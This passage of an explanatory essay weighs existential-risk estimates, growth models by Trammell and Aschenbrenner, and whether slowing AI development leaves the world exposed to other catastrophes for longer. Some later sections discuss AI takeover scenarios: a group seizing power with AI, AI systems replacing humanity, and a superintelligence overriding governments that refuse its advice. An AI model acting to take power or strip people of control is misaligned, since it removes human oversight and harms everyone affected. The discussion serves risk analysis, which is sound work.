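| Engineered pathogens | about 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Advanced AI | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |
| All causes | about 17% | 6% | 1% |

We would expect Ord's figures to be higher, because they include permanent collapse as well as extinction. Even so, the estimates for engineered pathogens differ by a factor of 300. These are informed opinions, and months of argument during the tournament did little to bring the groups' views closer together. The superforecasters also gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, so their low figure for AI risk may deserve less trust than their others. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen since 2020 and the risk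 from nuclear war had risen.

Even the superforecasters thought human-made dangers were much larger than natural ones. Their estimate of 1 per cent by 2100 is about 1 in 8,000 a year, roughly a hundred times the upper limit of 1 in 870,000 for natural risk. Ord put all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 for the century. If any of these estimates is roughly right, technology has so far added far more existential risk than wealth has removed, and the existential claim has been false since 1945, though it may become true later.

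### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to expect greater dangers from future technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. People can't put a ball back because they don't know how to undo a discovery.

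His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion from simple materials. In reality, making one takes rare uranium or plutonium and a large industrial effort, but nobody knew that until physicists investigated. If a few people with a grudge had been able to destroy a city, some of them would have done it.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need cooperation between states, and some people want to do harm. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a comparable economic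 collapse, so it need not be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom did not claim to have proved that the urn contains a black ball. A long run of harmless draws is weak evidence that it does not, since a civilisation that had drawn one might not have survived. But the urn comparison omits that some inventions make others less dangerous, as vaccines do for viruses. His remedies, intensive surveillance and strong world government, could also create a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

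### Less time in danger

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that growth could nevertheless be the way out. His later work with Philip Trammell, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begins with a simple model in which the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Let *A* be the level of technology, *h*(*A*) the hazard rate at that level, and *v*(*A*) the speed at which technology is advancing when it gets there. The total risk, *X*, adds up the hazard rate over every level, divided by the speed:

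*X* = ∫ *h*(*A*) / *v*(*A*) d*A*

chance of surviving forever = e^(−*X*)

Dividing by speed works because a society that passes through a level of technology twice as fast spends half as long there. Suppose technology goes through three stages of 50 years, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 per cent a year, and is then perfectly safe. The risks add up to 0.25, and the chance of survival is 78 per cent. If everything goes twice as fast, the total is 0.125 and the chance of survival is 88 per cent. But in year 30 the faster society is in the middle stage, where the hazard rate is three times as high as in the first. To people living then, speed would seem to make the world more dangerous, even though it makes humanity more likely to survive.

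The total hazard over time is finite only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough. If it never does, catastrophe is certain in the end, and faster progress cannot make it any more likely. Permanent stagnation also makes catastrophe certain, because it keeps the hazard rate constant and above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might fall, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

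Growth may take a very long time to make the world safer, though. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that if risk is low now and would rise to a high peak with growth, stagnation might be better. At a hazard rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, a stagnant world would take about 36,000 years to reach a 30 per cent cumulative chance of catastrophe. A growing world might face that much risk within a few centuries. Growth would still be better over an infinite future, but someone who cares mostly about the next thousand years would have good reason to prefer stagnation.

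### Buying safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can sacrifice consumption for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for disease detection:

*C* = *A* × *x*

*h* = *k* × *A*ᵅ × *x*ᵝ

Here *C* is what people consume and *x* is the share of possible consumption that they keep. If *x* is 0.9, they give up a tenth for safety. The constant *k* sets the overall level of danger, α measures how much technology raises the hazard rate, and β measures how much sacrifice lowers it. In this model, technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people sacrifice consumption to prevent it.

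Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so the hazard rate falls if a society holds its living standard constant and spends all its new capacity on safety. They also assume that β is greater than 1, so each extra sacrifice adds less safety than the last.

Another number, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With γ at 1.5, doubling someone's consumption makes an extra pound worth about a third as much to them. As people grow richer they therefore lose less by giving up some consumption, and they have a better life to protect. A poor society makes no sacrifice, so its hazard rate rises with technology. Past some level of wealth it starts to sacrifice, and the rate falls. This is the existential risk Kuznets curve. In the long run, if γ is above 1, the hazard rate falls each year by

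(β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1) × *g*

where *g* is the growth rate of technology. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard rate doesn't fall fast enough, and catastrophe is certain in the end. Most economists' estimates of γ are above 1, but they come from how people save and work, not from choices about extinction.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated the curve with growth at 2 per cent, α at 1, β at 2 and γ at 1.5. They set today's hazard rate at 0.1 per cent a year, the figure the economist Nicholas Stern assumed in a review of climate policy. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern's figure was at least ten times too high. In the simulation, the hazard rate doubles every 35 years until about the middle of this century, when it peaks near 0.18 per cent. It then falls slowly, eventually halving about every 170 years. The simulated chance of surviving indefinitely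 is about 65 per cent.

In the model, jumping ten years ahead in technology raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it avoids ten years of risk at roughly 0.1 per cent a year. A lasting increase in growth has a larger effect, and people who expect a richer future also have more reason to protect it now.

With these values, the formula implies that the share of possible consumption people keep falls by at least 1.2 per cent a year in the long run. After two centuries, they would be giving up about nine-tenths of their possible consumption for safety. They would still be richer than before, because their actual consumption would keep growing at about 0.8 per cent a year. But no society has ever spent nine-tenths of its capacity on safety, and the curve falls only if people are willing to approach that share.

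The equation for the hazard rate has little evidence behind it. *existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the 2020 model, calls that model's equation a vast simplification and notes that long-run survival depends heavily on the values of its constants. The same is true of the newer equation. Nobody has measured α or β, and if α is larger than β, speeding up or slowing down makes no difference to survival.

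### When speed itself adds risk

The argument so far concerns state risk, which builds up with time spent in a condition, such as living with nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes from moving to a new condition, such as by first testing an unfamiliar technology, and doesn't depend on how long the move takes. Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that slowing down adds months of state risk but doesn't change the risk from each step forward.

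Trammell and Aschenbrenner include transition risk by multiplying the hazard rate by *v*ᶻ, the speed of technology raised to a power *z*. If *z* is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly danger and halves the time, so the total stays the same. If *z* is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly danger, and the total doubles. This could happen if several risky projects at once overload the people who check them. In an invented example that combines state risk with transition risk at *z* = 2, the safest speed is somewhere in the middle:

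| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 16% | 1% | 17% |
| Present speed | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| Double | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Four times | 2% | 8% | 10% |

The latest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concludes that the growth rate with the least risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, quotes a passage from it according to which the safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM takes this to mean that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. That does not follow, because the safest rate can be positive and still lower than the present one. If the present speed carried 2 per cent state risk and 8 per cent transition risk, for example, the safest speed would be half the present one.

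With good policy, faster progress can be safer even when *z* is above 1, because it gives people a reason to take more precautions. With the simulation's values, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if *z* is below 5 and people are already making sacrifices. But this assumes that one precaution can cover many projects, as testing sewage for new viruses does, whereas every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their equation exaggerates this advantage.

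### When policy fails

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a case in which faster technological growth is fatal. Suppose safety measures improve with time at the same pace however fast technology grows, so that the hazard rate at time *t* is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology. If *A* grows like the square root of time, the total risk is finite and humanity has a chance of surviving. If it grows like time to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Something like this could happen if treaties and inspection agencies take decades to build, however rich the countries involved are. Speeding up only the dangerous technologies can cause the same problem, while a faster vaccine programme can reduce the risk.

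Their result therefore depends heavily on sensible policy. The planner in the model doesn't need to care much about the distant future but does act for everyone, whereas real governments and companies compete. A country that gives up a weapon bears all of the disadvantage but shares the benefit with its rivals, so all of them may keep it even though each would be safer if none did. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that market structure and institutions affect how competing AI developers divide their effort between speed and safety. More wealth does not obviously fix this, since richer rivals can also spend more on racing.

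A planner might also refuse a dangerous technology altogether. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner with realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction from AI, and might prefer not to build the technology if that chance can't be eliminated. The exception is when life can keep getting better without limit as people grow richer, because the possible gains can then outweigh the risk of extinction. The falling value of extra wealth, which produces the Kuznets curve, thus also weakens the case for taking a new risk to get rich sooner.

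### Is this a time of perils?

If the chance of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect about four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk to 10 per cent raises that to only 4.5, because the risk in each later century is still 20 per cent. People who think that existential risk is high now and that humanity could still have a vast future need to assume the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk will become very low if humanity gets through the present period.

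The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that societies become safer from catastrophe as they grow richer. According to Harris (2023), in *Summary*, he thinks the Kuznets curve is the best argument for this hypothesis but finds three faults with it. The most important is that in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the danger comes from consumption, as with factory pollution, so a rich society can reduce it by consuming less. But the worst dangers come from technology, and consuming less would not reduce biologists' ability to engineer a virus.

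Thorstad also doubts that more work on safety always makes people safer. Deflecting large asteroids, for example, would need new technology that someone could also use to steer an asteroid towards Earth. And even if the model describes the best policy, real societies may not follow it.

He finds other arguments for the hypothesis no more persuasive. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, and perhaps more united. But some countries already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would count the harm of extinction only about seven times as heavily as those countries' governments could. Colonies on other planets would help against an asteroid, but much less against engineered diseases or hostile AI.

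Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model answers Thorstad, because the hazard rate now rises with technology itself. It does answer the narrow objection, but its conclusion now depends on the assumption that β exceeds α, which means that people can always undo the added danger by sacrificing enough consumption. That may be true of a factory, which a government can close, but it is less clear for knowledge that a single hostile group could use.

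One reader of Harris's summary objected that Thorstad had set aside advanced AI, which might end the time of perils by managing other risks. The reader thought this was the main reason people believe in the time of perils. Another reader, Wei Dai, asked what could keep the risk at 10 per cent a century forever. He argued that once a civilisation had learned nearly everything, no new invention could surprise it, and it could build defences against every known danger. He allowed perhaps a 20 per cent chance that some threat has no affordable defence. This is a good argument that risk could fall eventually, but it leaves open how many dangerous inventions come first.

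If Thorstad is right and the hazard rate never falls far, growth cannot save humanity in the long run, but it can still change how long humanity survives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that when γ is below 1, faster growth can shorten civilisation's expected life because it brings a permanently higher hazard rate sooner. In a 2025 conference talk, they noted that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

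### Do richer societies spend more on rare catastrophes?

The Kuznets curve holds only if people give up a growing share of their income for safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that economic models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data. The best evidence concerns dangers that people face individually. Americans spent about 5 per cent of national income on health care in 1960 and spend more than 17 per cent today, though higher prices and an older population explain part of the increase.

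Rich countries have also reduced some shared dangers. American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, have fallen by more than 90 per cent since 1970. In 1987, a few years after scientists found the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage it. This was easier because substitutes were cheap and rich countries' own citizens were at risk of skin cancer. Fossil fuels are harder to replace, and the carbon dioxide they emit does much of its harm elsewhere and later. World emissions of it have kept rising.

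Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that 300 years ago people hardly had the idea of a human-made existential catastrophe and spent nothing to prevent one. They cite Ord's estimate that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk, or about one part in 850,000 of world income. They think this figure greatly understates the true sacrifice because it leaves out the cost of regulations and spending that also guards against smaller disasters. For example, it excludes safeguards at nuclear power stations.

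Much of the money for reducing catastrophic risks comes from a few donors. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, calculated that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by a Facebook founder and his wife, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and more than $37 million for other global catastrophic risks. These grants show that very rich people may pay for safety, but they aren't evidence that voters will.

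Public spending does not clearly follow the size of the danger. NASA's budget for finding and deflecting asteroids grew from about $4 million in 2009 to about $150 million a decade later, although Ord put the chance of an asteroid causing an existential catastrophe this century at one in a million. He noted in 2020 that the office supporting the treaty against biological weapons had four staff and an annual budget of $1.4 million, smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Rich countries also cut their pandemic preparation within a few years of COVID-19.

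The largest reduction in a human-made existential danger had little to do with wealth. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now. Most of the fall came when the Cold War ended, and Russia dismantled thousands of warheads during the 1990s while its economy was collapsing. In 2024 the nine countries with nuclear weapons spent about $100 billion on them, roughly a thousand times Ord's estimate of spending on preventing existential catastrophe. Supporters of deterrence would count some of that $100 billion as spending on safety, because they believe the weapons prevent a war between great powers.

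## Would slowing AI development leave the world exposed to other catastrophes for longer?

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies began to call for slower AI development, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). One objection is that a slowdown would leave humanity exposed to other dangers for longer.

The objection to slowing AI development is that it would also delay superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. If a superintelligence were aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued the goals people intended, it could design defences against engineered viruses, deflect asteroids and help governments avoid wars. Each year of delay would therefore add a year in which people face these dangers without its help.

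Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that forgoing a risky AI project would also be dangerous, and he expects existential risk from other technologies to increase. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, goes further and argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

### McAleese's comparison

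In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would cut that chance by about 1 percentage point. For the risk of waiting, he used Ord's estimates for nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural events such as asteroids, which together come to about 0.3 per cent a century, or 0.003 per cent a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

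Engineered pathogens and other future technologies are a much larger danger. Ord's estimates of the risk from them add up to about 8 per cent this century, close to his 10 per cent for AI. McAleese treats them as transition risks, which humanity has to face whenever the technologies arrive. If superintelligence comes first, it can help people through them, which he considers the strongest argument for speeding up AI.

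Spread evenly over the century, an 8 per cent risk is less than 0.1 points a year, still far below the 1-point reduction that McAleese thinks a year of research would bring. But transition risks may not arrive evenly. Suppose a technology with a 3 per cent risk is due in 2036 and an aligned superintelligence would remove that risk. Delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2035 would then add no risk from that technology, while delaying it from 2035 to 2037 would add the full 3 points.

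McAleese's conclusion depends mostly on his guess that AI risk falls by 1 percentage point a year. He assumes that a growing number of researchers will make up for the problems getting harder as the easy ones are solved. If progress instead stalled when AI risk had fallen to 30 per cent, further delay would add background risk without reducing AI risk.

### How far does AI risk have to fall?

It is possible to do the calculation without guessing how fast safety research works, by asking how much AI risk would have to fall for a delay to be worthwhile. If people wait *n* years and then build superintelligence,

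chance of avoiding catastrophe = (1 − *h*)ⁿ × (1 − *p*)

where *h* is the background hazard and *p* is the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if people build it at that point. The formula assumes that a superintelligence that goes well ends all other existential risk at once. With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay costs about 1 percentage point.

In a 2025 forum discussion, *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, a commenter called Denkenberger used these figures to write that if AI built now would carry a 10 per cent risk, waiting makes sense if a decade can bring that below 9 per cent. The formula gives a threshold of 9.1 per cent, which changes with the starting risk.

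| AI risk if built now | Level it must fall below in ten years | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 4% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9% |
| 2% | 1.0% | about half |
| 0.4% | no fall is enough | – |

If AI is very risky, the world gives up less protection against other catastrophes by waiting, because building AI now would be less likely to bring that protection. Many public estimates of the risk are high. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, 10 to 20 per cent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and about 20 per cent from Elon Musk. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts it at about 50 per cent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Hinton called such figures wild guesses, and Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks AI is much less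 likely to destroy humanity than nuclear war is.

The background hazard is just as uncertain, since 0.1 per cent a year is only the climate review's assumption. The estimates from Ord, the specialists and the superforecasters are lower than that when AI risk is excluded. The next table shows how many percentage points of risk a ten-year delay would add, assuming superintelligence would remove the whole hazard.

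| Background hazard today | Falls 5% a year | Stays the same | Rises 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008% a year (superforecasters) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.04% a year (specialists) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.08% a year (Ord) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% a year (climate review) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Over a decade, the hazard's level matters far more than its trend. The top and bottom rows differ about twelvefold, while the left and right columns differ by a factor of about 1.6. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model, where the hazard is still rising, the delay adds about 1.1 percentage points of risk. Trends matter much more over longer delays. Starting from a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, a fifty-year delay would add about 2 points if the hazard fell by 5 per cent a year, 5 points if it stayed the same, and 19 points if it rose by 5 per cent a year.

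All of these figures shrink if superintelligence would remove only part of the hazard. If it would remove half, for example, a delay would add half as much risk. McAleese assumes that an aligned superintelligence could remove all of it, more or less by definition. That is easier to imagine for a new virus than for nuclear war. An AI could design a vaccine, but it could prevent a nuclear war only if the governments that own the weapons took its advice or lost the power to refuse it.

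People who give low estimates for AI risk also tend to give low estimates for other risks. With Ord's figures for both, AI risk would have to fall by about 7 per cent of its starting level over the decade to justify the delay. With the specialists' figures it would have to fall by about 13 per cent, and with the superforecasters' by about 19 per cent. These people disagree 25-fold about how dangerous AI is, yet on all of their estimates a decade of waiting pays off if safety work reduces the danger by about 2 per cent a year. (Their AI estimates run to 2100 and allow for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. The risk from actually building it would be higher, so the required fall would be smaller.)

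A fall of 2 per cent a year seems easy to achieve, but nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. In Gan's model, an AI company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops its AI systems along the path it would otherwise have followed, up to a year late. The chance of catastrophe is about 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. The model leaves out other dangers, but an extra year with a 0.1 per cent risk from them would hardly change the comparison.

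The 75 per cent figure comes from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgements, so that a company using all its computing power for it halves the danger every 2.9 months. If safety research achieved nothing, a delay would only add months of exposure to the AI models already in use.

Most delays under discussion in 2026 are much shorter than ten years. According to Gan, Amodei has argued that slowing down could give safety work another year or two. At a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, a delay of that length would add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of risk from other dangers. The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting the existential risk that each leading company may cause, with 1 per cent a month as an example. One company at that limit would cause as much risk in a month as all other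 dangers would in a decade.

### Ageing and disease

Bostrom asks which launch date for superintelligence would be best for people already alive. He begins with the danger from other technologies, but his calculations are mainly about ordinary deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease, and he hopes superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average, which he treats as a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and people live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now gives people a longer expected life than never launching it when

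(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a risk that high. The inequality compares launching now with never launching, and if AI is getting safer it may be better to wait.

Binder (2021) gives a rule for how long to wait in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. People should keep waiting as long as an extra year of safety work adds more to the chance of success than the background hazard takes away. If AI risk falls at a steady proportional rate *r*, the risk at which they should stop waiting is

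*p* = *h* / (*h* + *r*)

If AI risk falls by 10 per cent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, someone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe should launch AI when its risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, that takes about 39 years. Bostrom's model leads to nearly the same formula, but with the chance of dying from any cause in place of the background hazard. If that chance is 2.5 per cent a year, someone trying to lengthen the lives of people now alive should launch when AI risk reaches about 20 per cent, which takes about 9 years from the same starting risk.

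The two arguments therefore need separate treatment. Someone who says that delay is dangerous because of pandemics and nuclear war, and then quotes Bostrom's short waiting times, has replaced a hazard of perhaps 0.1 per cent with one 25 times as large. Even severe pandemics add little to the larger figure. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza happens about once in 880 years. If each lasted three years, such epidemics would kill an average of about 160,000 people a year over the long run, about as many as now die of all causes in a day. Still larger epidemics would add to this, but ageing would remain by far the biggest cause of death.

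Bostrom planned to work out the best timing for reducing existential risk in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but he wrote in the preface to an online version that he had left this for future work that "might never get done". In a discussion of the paper, he told a critic that he would not argue that counting only the interests of existing people is correct, though he thinks it may be one part of a better view. In 2003 he showed that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worth it when they reduce existential risk.

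Bostrom's later models also allow that people may value a tenth century of life less than a first and care less about the distant future, and that safety research may speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. In these models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called this sort of acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and by Bostrom's account older people have more to gain from an early launch than younger ones.

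Matthew Barnett, a critic of proposals to pause AI, gives even more weight to people now alive. He argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, civilisation might continue through AI minds whose lives could matter as much as ours. Human extinction would then be a disaster for the people who died but not the loss of all future value, so preventing it would not automatically outweigh saving lives through faster medical progress. His conclusion depends on whether such systems would be conscious and have lives worth living, which nobody knows.

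### What the disaster record can contribute

The argument that slowing AI would prolong exposure to other catastrophes requires two beliefs that are awkward to combine. The yearly chance of existential catastrophe must fall a long way once people build superintelligence, but not fall much through ordinary growth before then. People who think wealth and ordinary technology are already making civilisation safer therefore have less reason to hurry, while those who think they are making it more dangerous have more reason, provided that AI is an exception.

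Falling death rates from storms, floods and famines do not settle this question, because none of those disasters came close to ending civilisation. The yearly chance of another epidemic like the 1918 influenza is also about 0.1 per cent, so the numbers are easy to confuse. Using the chance of a terrible but survivable event as the background risk of civilisation ending would greatly exaggerate the danger of slowing AI development.

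Pandemic records are slightly more relevant, because engineered pathogens account for much of the background hazard in most estimates. But we can't infer from COVID-19's death toll or the speed of its vaccines how likely someone is to build and release a virus that could kill nearly everyone.

### Could AI make other dangers worse first?

The calculations so far assume that AI only removes other hazards. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) disputes this. Nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, it argues, but faster science brings that knowledge closer, even if every AI system refuses to help with weapons. If AI makes a century of progress in biology happen in a decade, a malicious scientist might be able to do in 2036 what would otherwise have been impossible until 2126.

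As the post concedes, each discovery might be no more dangerous than it would be without AI. But governments would have much less time to notice and respond to each new danger. The same problem appears in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's fatal case, where safety measures improve at the same pace however fast technology grows.

The best available estimate of AI's effect on another hazard comes from a survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons Risk*, the experts put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent with certain AI capabilities. These estimates are judgements, and the threshold of 100,000 deaths is far short of extinction. The capabilities are no longer hypothetical, though. OpenAI's o3, by now an old model, scored at the 94th percentile on a test of virology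 skills, and Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

Defenders may have the advantage in computer security. A commenter on the biology post pointed to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find hidden flaws in software. An attacker could use it to break in, but software companies that get it first can repair the flaws before anyone exploits them. Another commenter agreed about software but doubted that this would work in biology, where the target is every living thing and nobody can send out a fix overnight.

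Bostrom also worries that systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons, control vast swarms of drones, disrupt politics, or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to start a major war. If death rates change sharply around that time, he expects them to rise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a small group might use AI to seize a country or a company before anyone had a superintelligence that could stop them, and then control superintelligence when it came.

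These dangers affect when a pause would add the least risk. Suppose the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year until AI comes close to superintelligence, then 0.5 per cent a year until superintelligence arrives. The fivefold rise comes from the survey and may not apply to extinction. The world has to go through the dangerous period sooner or later, so a ten-year pause before it adds about 1 percentage point of risk, while a ten-year pause during it adds about 5.

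Bostrom recommends a late pause because researchers learn most when they can study the real system. But waiting is also most dangerous then. A six-month pause would add only about 0.25 points of risk on these figures, so it could still be worthwhile. A long one would need much better evidence that safety work was making progress.

Rushing through the dangerous period creates its own risks. According to the biology post, the risk from pathogens is lowest if AI goes quickly from speeding up research to controlling everything that could go wrong, but this leaves very little time to make the AI safe. The author also doubts that people could remain in charge of a world in which AI prevented anyone from ever making a dangerous virus. If that protection required a permanent loss of human freedom, it could itself be an existential catastrophe.

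### Pauses that fail, and pauses that never end

A delay reduces AI risk only if people use the time well. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) lists three things that safe development requires: progress in making AI safe, the ability to measure how dangerous it is, and the ability to hold back. A pause that also stopped safety research would expose the world to the same background hazard as one that let it continue, but would reduce AI risk much less.

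Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move to secret projects or to less scrupulous countries, or a military exemption could shift it towards weapons. An early pause that seemed pointless could make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help more. Enforcing a worldwide ban might also require a powerful surveillance system, which could outlast its purpose.

Computer hardware would keep improving during a pause on AI models, so development could jump forward when the pause ended. McAleese worries that cheap hardware would also let many more groups build superintelligence, including some with no safety staff. In Gan's model, the same growth in computing power makes the delay safer. If computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety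 research. Whether this growth helps or harms depends on who has the computers and whether anyone can make those groups follow the schedule.

Rivals may also accept more risk than humanity as a whole should. By Binder's formula, a government that puts its yearly chance of being destroyed at 1 per cent would launch once AI risk fell to about 9 per cent, rather than waiting for it to reach 1 per cent. Binder points out that if a new safety technique cut the risk from 12 to 8 per cent, this government would go from waiting to launching, which could leave humanity in more danger than if nobody had published the technique.

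The greatest danger of a pause may be that it becomes permanent. Never developing a technology that could vastly improve and protect human life might count as an existential catastrophe, and it would leave the background hazard in place for good. If it is an existential catastrophe, a 2 per cent chance of a pause becoming permanent is about twice as bad as ten years of background hazard.

wolajacy thinks that this is likely, because rapid AI progress depends on a huge flow of investment that would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks the chance of a halt lasting for an extremely long time is low. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares the fear to that of a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She is probably right about a pause of a year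 or two, since the knowledge, factories and commercial reasons to continue would all survive it. A long international ban is harder to judge, because the institutions that enforced it might come to depend on it.

Some proposals are designed to limit these dangers. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) favours a conditional pause in which one leading company stops working on more capable models and moves its staff to safety research and products. If other companies don't follow, it resumes that work. The company could end such a pause before losing its competitive position, although the pause would also gain less time.

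### Protection without superintelligence

Delaying AI would do less harm if people could reduce other catastrophic risks without it. McAleese favours what Bostrom has called differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. If people delayed engineered pathogens and other dangerous technologies along with superintelligence, they would not face those dangers while waiting for superintelligence to help. But this would need cooperation on several technologies at once, and a single country's refusal could make it fail.

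Other measures need less cooperation. One commenter on the biology post suggested building narrow AI systems to watch for signs of biological weapons and detect outbreaks, and another wanted cleaner indoor air and routine checks of sewage for new viruses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA could cut the yearly risk from 1.5 to about 0.4 per cent. That would remove most of the increase without requiring more capable AI, though it would leave the original 0.3 per cent.

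Societies can reduce some risks without superintelligence. Bangladesh reduced its cyclone deaths with warnings and shelters, and sewage testing, vaccines and quarantine all work against disease. But these defences dealt with hazards that people had seen many times. Governments can practise for the next cyclone, but they might not get a second chance after the first attack with an engineered virus. Narrow tools would also do little about nuclear weapons. The largest reduction in those weapons so far came from a change in relations between governments.
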